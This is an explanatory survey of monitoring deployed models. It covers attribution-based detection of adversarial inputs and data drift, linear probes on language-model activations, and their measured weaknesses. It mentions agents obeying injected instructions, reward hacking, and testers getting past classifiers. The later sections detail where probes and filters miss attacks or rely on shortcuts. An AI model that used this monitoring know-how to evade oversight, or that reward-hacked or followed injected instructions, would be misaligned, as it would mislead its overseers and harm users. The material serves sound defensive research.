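Confidence is the simplest signal to compute, but its usual form, a probability, discards useful information. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then applies the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. With two classes, logits of 20 and 0 give a probability that rounds to 100%, and so do logits of 60 and 0. Some attack programs keep optimising long after the probability has reached 100%. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial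 Examples Require a Complex Defense*, found that such over-optimised images can be detected from their logits. Their detector needs only a threshold based on the interquartile range, and it becomes more effective at higher image resolutions. It does not address attacks that stop optimising earlier.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) reports a related finding for handwritten digits. The highest and lowest logits alone separated normal digits fairly well from attacks, errors and unrelated images, but this separation was lost after softmax. Fidel and colleagues also list an earlier detector that adds noise to the input and measures how the logits change. It caught almost all attacks of one type with very few false alarms. A new explanation-based detector should have to beat simple tests on logits, and comparing AUROCs from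 studies that used different attacks cannot show whether it does.

A defender can also look for traces of tampering in the image itself. *FeatureLens* (2025) feeds just 37 measurements of the image to a small classifier, which relies mainly on patterns of spatial frequency and brightness gradients. It uses SHAP to explain the classifier's decision to an analyst rather than to detect the attack, so it doesn't need to explain the attacked model for every input. An explanation may also be more useful at that stage, when the analyst has an alert to investigate.

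### Computing cost

The time needed to compute an explanation depends mostly on how many times the software has to run the model. Fidel and colleagues' signature is probably among the fastest to compute, because the network runs once as usual and the only extra work is explaining the step from the penultimate layer to the output.

Leave-one-out attribution, at the other extreme, runs the model again for each pixel it masks. This takes 1,024 extra runs for a CIFAR-10 image and 50,176 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A service that receives a million CIFAR-10 images a day would need about a billion extra runs a day. Yang and colleagues obtain the scores for the middle layers from the same runs, so those scores require no further queries. Watson and Al Moubayed call leave-one-out impractical for X-rays and instead use a gradient-based estimate of SHAP values, which does not require more computation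 with every added pixel in the same way.

Kernel SHAP, which needs no access to the model's internals, falls in between. Maseno and colleagues used 100 sampled subsets of features and 50 background examples for each input. If the software runs every subset with every background example, as is usual, one explanation takes 5,000 evaluations of the model. They used the method on only 100 pairs of inputs because it required so much computation. For comparison, functional attribution, the method that also detects backdoors, took at least 12 seconds per input on a language model.

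A network monitor may have only milliseconds to check each flow. An operator could let the traffic through and generate the explanation afterwards, but would then learn of an attack only after it had succeeded.

### When attacks are rare

Most of these studies test on about as many attacks as normal inputs, whereas attacks on a real service are rare. Take again a service that receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% catches 90 attacks and raises 49,995 false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is

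$$\frac{90}{90 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0018$$

or about 0.2%. If an analyst spent one minute on each alert, a day's alerts would take about 835 hours.

The table applies the same assumption of 100 attacks in a million inputs to two of the better published results. Both results are optimistic because the attackers in those tests did not try to evade the detector.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
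|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| ML-LOO, C&W on ResNet | 86% | 1% | 86 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| SHAP fingerprints, DeepFool | 99% | 0.45% | 99 | 4,500 | 2.2% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps, since detecting every attack would add only ten real alerts to the 90 in the example. For half of the alerts to be real at a detection rate of 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

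None of these experiments is large enough to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.009%. Yang and colleagues tested each attack with 1,000 normal images, so their 1% threshold depends on about ten images. Sharma and colleagues' 10,000 clean flows would produce about one false alarm at a rate of 0.009%. A tester would need roughly 33,000 normal inputs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. Those inputs would also have to resemble the ones the service receives later, since ordinary changes in the data can alter explanations without any attack.

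As with functional attribution, an operator can reduce the load by explaining only the inputs that a cheaper detector flags. In the example, the operator would explain 50,085 inputs a day instead of a million. If the second detector also caught 90% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 81 real alerts and 2,500 false ones would remain, so about 3% of alerts would be real. In practice, the mistakes are probably related, because a blurred photograph or an unusual patient may trigger both detectors.

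Grouping alerts by sender can also help detect attacks, because an attacker who can only query the model may need hundreds of attempts. At the example's rates, an account that sent 500 altered inputs would cause about 450 alerts, while one that sent 500 ordinary inputs would cause about 25. Grouping does not help when an attacker prepares the input on a copy of the model and sends it once.

For the alerts that remain, an analyst needs to know which parts of the input to examine. For classifiers that run on many random subsets of the features and take a vote, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) guarantees that a minimum number of the altered features will rank among the most important after a successful attack, provided the attacker changes no more than a set number. Altered features can affect only the votes of subsets that contain at least one of them. To change the overall result, they must sway many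 votes, which also raises their importance scores. The ranking alone does not show whether an attack took place, because harmless inputs also have highest-ranked features.

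## Tracking changes in explanations after deployment

A deployed model can get worse without an attacker, because the world changes while the model stays the same. Detectors for manipulated inputs check one input at a time, so they may miss a shift in the whole population if each input looks ordinary. To notice such a shift, an operator has to compare batches of inputs over time.

The most direct method is to compare the model's predictions with what actually happened, known as the true labels. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, note that labels arrive automatically and almost immediately in online advertising. In medical imaging, specialists have to produce them, and they sometimes disagree. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.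 Operators without labels usually monitor the model's inputs and outputs instead.

A six-year simulation at an Australian hospital shows that a single indicator can be misleading. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients would be admitted. They then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from the next six years. By a standard measure of change, patients' recorded complaints differed strongly from the training data in all but one quarter. Yet the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, while the average daily error in the predicted number of beds went from 0.04 to 7.42.

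The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can hold steady while the predicted bed count becomes inaccurate. If every predicted probability is a little too high, the ranking stays the same but the total is too high. The hospital had about 208 visits a day, so an error of 7.42 beds corresponds to about 3.6 percentage points per patient. Retraining every three or six months reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds. An operator who watched only the AUROC might have had no alarm, while one who watched only the complaints would have had an alarm almost every quarter, even though most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

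### Types of drift

Input drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. For a lender, this happens when applicants become younger on average. Concept drift is a change in that relation. In a recession, an applicant with the same income and history may become less likely to repay. Klaise and colleagues also describe label shift, in which some outcomes become more common but the inputs associated with each outcome stay the same. For example, more patients may have flu, but with the usual symptoms.

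Attribution drift is a change in which features the model relies on. Attribution software uses only the model and its inputs, not the true labels, so if the operator keeps the model and the background data fixed, only a change in the inputs can cause attribution drift, and concept drift alone cannot. Monitoring attributions has an advantage over monitoring the inputs directly because attributions weight each change by how much the feature influences the model. They may change a lot after a small shift in an influential feature, but they stay the same after even a large shift in a feature the model doesn't use.

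### Comparing feature rankings

Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for building and running models, includes a simple test for attribution drift. Its operator, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the test in *Feature attribution drift for models in production*. The software ranks the features by their attributions in live data, then checks whether the features that mattered most in training still rank near the top. The score is the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure borrowed from search engines:

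$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{iDCG}}, \qquad \mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{a(f'_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f'_i$ is the feature in position $i$ of the live ranking, $a$ is its attribution in the training data, and $m$ is the number of features. The ideal value, iDCG, is the same sum with the features in their training order.

Suppose features A, B and C had attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in training, and the live order is C, B, A.

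| Position | Divisor | Live order | Contribution | Training order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | C (0.1) | 0.100 | A (0.6) | 0.600 |
| 2 | 1.585 | B (0.3) | 0.189 | B (0.3) | 0.189 |
| 3 | 2.000 | A (0.6) | 0.300 | C (0.1) | 0.050 |
| Total | | | 0.589 | | 0.839 |

The NDCG is 0.589 / 0.839, or about 0.70. SageMaker raises an alert when the score is below 0.90, so this change would trigger one. The ranking is already fully reversed, so no order of these three features can score lower than about 0.70, even though the scale nominally runs from 0 to 1.

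The test is most sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking. If only A and B swap places, the score is 0.87 and the operator gets an alert, but if only B and C swap, the score is 0.97 and no alert is sent. The sizes of the live attributions affect the score only if they change the order. If they moved to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the score would still be 1, even though the model would be relying on all three features almost equally.

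An alert also needs follow-up, because the log entry that AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* describes contains a score for each label but no feature names. The operator can find out which feature's attribution changed from the separate metrics listed in AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*.

AWS closed this monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, AWS says the open-source replacement supports equivalent detection of attribution drift, but it gives replacement instructions only for data quality, model quality and bias. One of the suggested replacements raises an alert by default when more than 30% of the input features drift. This rule counts every feature equally, so it would not raise an alert if only the dominant feature in a ten-feature model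 drifted.

### Telling old data from new by their explanations

A ranking discards most of the information in the attributions. Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing the whole distribution of SHAP values in old and new data, and called a difference between the two an explanation shift. They tested each feature's SHAP values separately. In a second paper with the same main title, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) replaced these separate tests with a classifier:

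1. The operator computes SHAP values for a batch of new data and for validation data, which come from the same source as the training data but played no part in training.
2. A second model, usually a logistic regression, learns to predict from the SHAP values alone whether an input is old or new.
3. The operator tests this second model on explanations it has not seen. An AUROC near 0.5 means that it cannot tell old from new, and a higher value indicates a shift.
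4. The second model's weights show which features' attributions have changed.

In symbols, the second model $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{x} \ell\bigl(g(\mathcal{S}(f,x)),\, a_x\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{S}(f,x)$ is the vector of SHAP values that explains model $f$ on input $x$, $a_x$ is 0 for old data and 1 for new, and $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers.

#### What the comparison can and cannot detect

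Since SHAP values and the base value sum to the output, two inputs with different outputs must have different explanations. Explanations can also differ when the outputs are the same. Suppose a model adds two features. In the old data, the first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two features swap values. The distribution of outputs stays the same, but the distribution of each feature's SHAP values changes because each feature now contributes what the other used to.

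Tests on single inputs can miss a change in the relationship between inputs. In another of the researchers' examples, a model learned to multiply two features that were independent in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each feature's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 samples from each period, a standard test found no significant difference in either feature (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but found a clear difference in the SHAP values of both (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). Both features average zero, so SHAP splits their product evenly between them. The correlation raises the average product from 0 to 0.2, and therefore each feature's average SHAP value from 0 to 0.1.

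| Change in the data | Tests on each input separately | Tests on outputs | Tests on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features that the model adds swap ranges | Detect it | Miss it | Detect it |
| Two features that the model multiplies become correlated | Miss it | Detect it | Detect it |
| A feature that the model ignores shifts | Raise a needless alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Only the relation to the labels changes | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it |

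Mougan and colleagues also argue that a new correlation between features changes a linear model's SHAP values, but their derivation fills in missing features with averages from the new data. An operator who keeps the background data fixed would not see this change, because each feature's SHAP values would then depend only on that feature's own distribution, which the new correlation does not change.

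The last row of the table describes the most serious limit. The 2022 paper includes an example in which SHAP values reveal concept drift, but it compares two models, one trained on the old labels and one on the new. A monitor without new labels has only the old model. The 2023 paper accordingly states that the method cannot detect concept drift or predict a loss of accuracy. The comparison is still useful when a developer retrains the model, because running the old and new models on the same inputs shows which reasons have changed, even if the overall pattern of outputs has not.

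#### The 2025 evaluation

In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) compared the classifier with other monitors, including the NDCG test. In one experiment, the correlation between two artificial features grew step by step. In another, based on US income data, people from an ethnic group absent from the training data made up a growing share of the new data. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's score and the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect. The income model was either a logistic regression or boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

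| Monitor | Growing correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on explanations | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| NDCG of feature rankings | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on outputs | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Distance between output distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Statistical test on each input | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

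The classifier on explanations was much more reliable than NDCG, which sometimes stopped rising while the shift continued, but its advantage over the other methods was smaller. Measuring the distance between output distributions worked almost as well in both experiments, and the plain input test worked equally well for the new group. The classifier on inputs may also have been at an unfair disadvantage in the first experiment. If it was a logistic regression like the one for explanations, it could not detect a correlation between two features whose averages stayed the same, though a more flexible classifier might have.

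An operator also can't work out where to set the alarm just from knowing that the score rises steadily with the shift. When half of the new data came from an unfamiliar group, the AUROC of the classifier on explanations ranged from 0.52 to about 0.63, depending on the types of model and classifier. A threshold that suits one model could therefore be useless for another. To choose a threshold, an operator would need false alarm rates over months of ordinary operation, which the evaluation doesn't include. The problem extends beyond this method, since *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers, found much research on monitoring but insufficient validation of how reliable explanations are.

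The best reason to use explanations to track changes may be that they show which features are involved. Mougan Navarro trained models on California census records from 2014 and applied them to data from 2018. For a model that predicts income, California had changed least and Puerto Rico differed most, mainly in the attributions for place of birth. These findings need checking, because for a model that predicts long commutes, the 2023 paper reports Puerto Rico as the most unusual place, while the 2025 thesis reports Kansas.

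### Explaining the errors

Once true labels arrive, the operator can explain the model's errors as well as its predictions. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) used SHAP to divide the loss on each case among the features. Features with negative values made the prediction more accurate, and those with positive values made it less accurate.

Suppose a model predicts how long operations last. It would predict 100 minutes without information about the room, and it adds 30 for room 6, where operations are usually long. If an operation there lasts 130 minutes, including the room reduces the squared error from 900 to 0, so the room's share of the loss is −900. If a fault in the records assigns room 6 to an operation that took place elsewhere and lasted 95 minutes, including the room increases the squared error from 25 to 1,225, so its share is +1,200.

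Lundberg and colleagues tried this on records of 147,000 hospital procedures from 2012 to 2016. They trained a model on the first year and treated the next three as its deployment. To imitate a common software fault, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the records. The overall error did not reveal the problem, probably because the two rooms accounted for only a small part of it, but a plot of the loss due to the room 6 feature clearly showed when the swap began.

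The method also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The loss attributed to general anaesthesia spiked soon after deployment, and the researchers traced this to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic records that affected some procedures. The second problem developed slowly. Knowing that a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first made the predictions more accurate but eventually made them worse, because new technology and staffing changes had altered how long procedures for the condition took. A method without labels could not have detected this concept drift on its own.

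This application suits the method well because the hospital knows the true duration as soon as the patient leaves the room. A lender would have to wait years to learn whether loans were repaid before it could draw the same plot. The number of plots is also a problem. The hospital model had 2,185 features, so if each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, staff would have to investigate about 22 false alarms a day. Lundberg and colleagues analyzed past data and did not measure how many alarms a live system would have raised.

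### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

The pandemic was a chance to test whether changes in attributions can give an earlier warning than a drop in accuracy. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts hospital admission from information available at triage. They trained it on 40,309 visits to the emergency department in Southampton, England, and tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the pandemic and 4,726 from during it. The AUROC fell from 0.856 on the first test set to 0.826 on the second.

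They tracked each feature's share of the explanation week by week. Patients were more likely to need admission during the pandemic, which generally made SHAP values larger. To correct for this, they took the absolute SHAP values for each patient and scaled them to add up to 1. For example, values of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 become shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A feature's share then rises only if that feature matters more relative to the others.

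In the first weeks of March 2020, the model's accuracy had not yet fallen by a statistically significant amount, but respiration rate, mode of arrival and the detailed triage category were already gaining influence on its predictions. This happened because fewer patients walked in with minor injuries, staff recorded vital signs more often, and the records system had no category for COVID-19 at first. Without that category, staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the specific symptoms in another field.

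This is some evidence for an early warning, but respiration rate had also peaked in December 2019, probably because of the flu season, while the model remained accurate. An operator who retrained the model at every such peak would have done so unnecessarily a few months before the pandemic. The researchers see both peaks as useful signs of respiratory illness in the community, but detecting illness is a different purpose from finding faults in the model.

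Duckworth and colleagues also suggest combining the two indicators. They consider a drop in accuracy with unchanged attributions a direct sign of concept drift, because the model is using its inputs as before but the outcomes have changed. The rule is helpful but not conclusive, and they acknowledge that they cannot formally detect concept drift. Corrupted labels would produce the same combination, whether they came from a clerical error or from an attacker trying to influence the next round of training.

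### Telling an attack from innocent change

None of the drift in these studies came from a real attacker, so they provide no detection rates for malicious drift. Klaise and colleagues cite more direct work, in which researchers scored how adversarial each input looked and then tested whether the distribution of scores had shifted. This method identified malicious drift effectively. Because it tests the scores of a whole batch together, it can detect manipulation even when the signs in each input are weak.

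An attack that alters only a few inputs hardly changes an average taken over the whole service. Suppose 100 of a service's million daily inputs are altered, and each alteration raises one feature's SHAP value by 0.5. The feature's average SHAP value rises by only 0.00005. If all 100 come from one account that sent 500 inputs that day, the average for that account rises by 0.1. Operators who want to detect attacks therefore need to compute drift for each source, such as an account, a hospital or a type of sensor, as well as for the whole service.

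The speed and extent of a change give some indication of its cause, but each pattern has both innocent and malicious explanations.

| Pattern | Innocent example | What an attacker might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, limited to one source or group | The fault in the anaesthesia records | Taken over a sensor, an account or a supplier's data feed |
| Sudden and general | The start of the pandemic | Replaced the model or tampered with the software that prepares its inputs |
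| Gradual, limited to one source or group | Changes in heart procedures | Submitted misleading data through one contributor, a little at a time |
| Gradual and general | An ageing patient population | Spread the same kind of data over many accounts |

A sudden change in one source deserves the quickest investigation, mostly because it is the easiest to investigate. The anaesthesia fault was such a change, and it was an accident. A gradual change can also come from an attack, since a patient attacker can keep each step small. Suppose a feature's share of the explanation rises by 0.01 a week and the alarm requires a change of 0.05. An operator who compares each week with the one before will never get an alarm, while one who compares each week with a fixed reference period will get one after five weeks. However, innocent changes also accumulate against a fixed reference, so the operator has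 to review and renew it from time to time.

After an alarm, the quickest check is to run a stored set of old inputs through the system again. If the model, background data and explanation software are unchanged, the attributions should match the stored ones, apart from small differences due to sampling. If they do not match, something has changed on the operator's side. Comparing the model file with the released version will show whether someone replaced it, and the update records may show a legitimate reason for the change.

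If the old attributions do match, the inputs have changed, and the operator can look for the sources responsible. Comparing a few of their inputs with the original records would expose a fault like the swapped operating rooms. The operator can also check who benefits from the change. A technical fault favours someone only by chance, while an attacker usually wants a particular result, such as approval of a loan or a "harmless" label for malware. A shift that consistently moves one group of accounts just past the approval threshold is therefore more suspicious than one that moves scores in both directions.

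The operator then needs true labels for a sample of the affected inputs, even if that means paying experts to provide them. If the model is still accurate on those inputs, the change is probably harmless for now. If it is not, dividing the loss among the features shows which are responsible. Labels matter most when the sources do not explain the change, because the operator cannot tell a new kind of customer from a new kind of fraud using attributions alone.

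Retraining should wait until these checks are complete. It is the usual remedy for drift not caused by an attack, and it worked reasonably well in Williams and colleagues' simulation. But if an attacker caused the drift, a model retrained on the new data would learn from the attacker's examples, as happened with the spam and malware filters that kept learning from their users. During the checks, the operator can exclude data from suspicious sources. After retraining, the operator can compare the old and new models' attributions on the same trusted inputs before releasing the new version.

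## Monitoring language models through their internal activations

Attributions suit a hospital model with a fixed list of inputs and one prediction per patient, but they suit language models poorly. A language model's input can be very long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested monitors on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and leave-one-out attribution would need an extra run of the model for each token. The output is also open-ended. A 500-token reply consists of 500 successive predictions, each with its own attributions, and the same harmful advice can be worded in many ways, so the operator has no fixed set of features to compare with a record of normal inputs. Agents also work in many steps, such as reading a document, calling a tool and acting on the result, so the text that caused a bad action may be far back in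 the conversation.

Operators mostly use three other sources of evidence: the model's activations, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and a second language model's assessment of the conversation. Activations require the least extra computation because the model has already produced them.

### Building a linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation vector into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

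Here $h$ holds the activations at one layer for one token, $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1, 0.5 and −2, and a constant of 0.5, the sum is 1.0 and $p$ is about 0.73. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is still small. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

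To train a probe, developers run the model on texts with known labels and store the activations. For Gemini, Google's language model, cybersecurity experts selected and labelled requests for help with attacks and similar but harmless requests, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic used artificial conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had a larger classifier score them. For prompt injection, researchers know the labels because they planted the injections themselves. A probe may not need many examples. The one in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached an AUROC of 0.909 with 256 examples.

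There is no standard layer to read. Kramár and colleagues used one from the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of all layers and found that a probe with fewer layers missed more attacks. Dong and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, and the best layer ranged from the second of 32 in one model to the later layers in others. A developer therefore has to compare layers on examples kept out of training. Dong and colleagues' main figures are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever layer did best on the test itself.

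The next decision, how to combine the token scores, can determine whether the probe works at all. The simplest choice is to average them. Suppose a prompt has 990 harmless tokens that each score −1 and 10 harmful ones that each score 5. The average is −0.94, so the probe does not flag the prompt. Taking the highest single score would catch it, but in a long prompt some harmless token is likely to score high by chance. A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest of those averages. Kramár and colleagues compared such rules on long prompts after training the probes only on short ones.

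| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average over the whole prompt, weighted by learned importance | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training the second type of probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

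A probe that checks a reply while the model is writing it is also difficult to train, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with the same harmless sentences as an innocent one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards uncertainty about those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues' training method gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty.

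Finally, the developer sets a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They gave a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary traffic, 5 to missing an attack and 2 to flagging a harmless cybersecurity question. A developer more worried about missed attacks would give them more weight and get a different threshold for the same probe.

### What an alarm explains

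An alarm from a probe means the activations resemble those of the positive training examples. It identifies a property and often the tokens where the score rose, which gives an analyst a starting point. It doesn't show which earlier text produced the activations, or whether the model used the property in its answer.

Dong and colleagues found that their probes could detect when an agent had just read an injected instruction, even in models that often went on to obey it. They also tested what the probes' scores track by measuring how strongly each model favoured various statements about its situation. In some models, the scores tracked how strongly the model favoured the statement that there was a risk of prompt injection. In others, they tracked more practical statements, such as that a tool result appeared to contain malicious instructions. Probes trained in the same way can therefore measure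 different things in different models.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to make activations more readable. They approximate an activation vector as a sum of many learned directions:

$$h \approx d_0 + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $d_0$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. Training forces most of the $a_i$ to be zero for any one token, so that each token involves only a few features. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. A probe can then use the feature activities as its inputs instead of the raw activations, and its largest weights belong to features with names.

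Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built such probes for the technology company Rakuten to find personal data in text. It reports that they outperformed other methods when trained on artificial data and tested on data from real use. Goodfire also points to published studies with negative results for sparse autoencoders, so the advantage may not extend to other tasks. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder also takes a lot of computation to train and may not contain a feature for the concept a policy needs.

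A feature's name is also only an interpretation. The earlier experiments on backdoors showed that a feature can identify a behaviour well without causing it, so an analyst has to change the feature and run the model again to test whether it is a cause.

### Harmful requests

The first version of Anthropic's system used separate language models to check users' questions and the model's replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in tests the system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers could also get past it, partly because the model that checked replies was not given the question.

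In Cunningham and colleagues' newer system, a linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier based on a small language model reads the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. Its probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Some of those refusals may have been of real attempts to get dangerous information, so the false alarm rate may be lower. The system uses about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a language-model classifier on every exchange.

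The probe saves money and can also improve detection. On a collection of known attacks, the probe and a language-model classifier had less overlap in their errors than two such classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier therefore let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers.

Hired testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the full system. In about 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the rate testers had found weaknesses in the older system, we would expect about four, but with numbers this small the difference could be luck.

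### Prompt injection

Harmful requests usually have a recognisable topic, but an injected instruction can be as ordinary as "send this file to the following address". Such an instruction is an attack because it came from a document and the user never asked for it.

Dong and colleagues studied whether probes can detect injections in AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent works in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. They labelled each point where the agent was about to act as positive if the latest tool result contained an injection. They trained the probes on two applications and tested them on cases where the application, the type of attack and the agent's standing instructions were all new. Across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979.

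The probe also triggered a defence. When its score was high, the software started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. In difficult cases, this cut the share of successful attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% for one model and from 34.6% to zero for another.

But the AUROC may be misleading about what the probes detect. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) predicted the same kind of labels from seven numbers, such as the number of messages in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. This simple baseline used neither the model nor the meaning of the text, yet its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer.

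Dong and colleagues argued that their probes relied less on shortcuts as the training set grew, citing a shrinking gap between training results and results in new settings. That argument works only for shortcuts that are missing from the new settings. An injection's position in the conversation is a clue in every AgentDojo application, so testing on a new application does not remove it.

In their own test, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with harmless cases at the same point in the same task. One such case is the "clean twin", which is the identical situation without the injection. They then trained new probes with clean twins and harmless look-alikes among the negative examples. The table gives the median share of cases flagged across six open models, counting a case as flagged when the probability is above 0.5.

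| Case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin (harmless) | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

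A better way of fitting the probe, on its own, reduced false alarms on clean twins in familiar applications from 80% to 59%, and the better training data accounts for the rest of the improvement. In new applications, the new probe still raised few false alarms but missed many more of the plain-text attacks.

The difference is much less visible with a stricter threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in familiar applications, and the standard one caught 79%. In new applications, the figures were 82% and 80%. A simple filter they trained on only the words of the tool output distinguished attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe did, but with a threshold set in the same way, it caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications. On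 this benchmark, one of the main benefits of reading activations is that a threshold set on the training applications still works in new ones.

Detectors that read different internal signals may also be detecting different things. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods on two models. Methods trained to detect injections or attack-related concepts were generally better at separating failed injections from harmless inputs. Methods based on shifts of attention, or on whether the model confuses an outsider's text with its user's, were better at separating successful ones. An operator needs the first kind to find out who is attacking, but may prefer the second to stop harmful actions.

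Anthropic uses injection probes in many of its products. In July 2026, it published the share of attack attempts that succeeded with and without these probes in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5. The figures below are for models that reason before they act.

| Model and task | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% |
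| Claude Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, operating a computer screen | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer screen | 0.54% | 0.25% |

For Opus 4.8, the probes stopped about 70% of the otherwise successful attacks in coding but only 28% when the model operated a screen. Training a newer model reduced the risk more than adding probes to the older one. In a browser test of Opus 5, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The test doesn't show how much the probes contributed. The attacking software in the coding tests had trained on earlier models, so those results are weak evidence of how well the probes would stop an attacker who adapts to them.

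### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key to a test. The model itself causes the problem, and its output may look excellent.

Goodfire looked for an internal sign of it. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the researchers describe taking simple artificial coding examples with and without cheating and subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other:

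$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{cheating}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

The more an activation vector points in the direction of $v$, the stronger the sign of cheating. To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described computer processors that manufacturers had designed to be fast only in speed tests. Another described a system that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information in the image for its own later use. Neither resembles the coding examples, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a style of code. However, the passages with the strongest activation do not show what moderate activation means, and a monitor has to classify many moderate cases.

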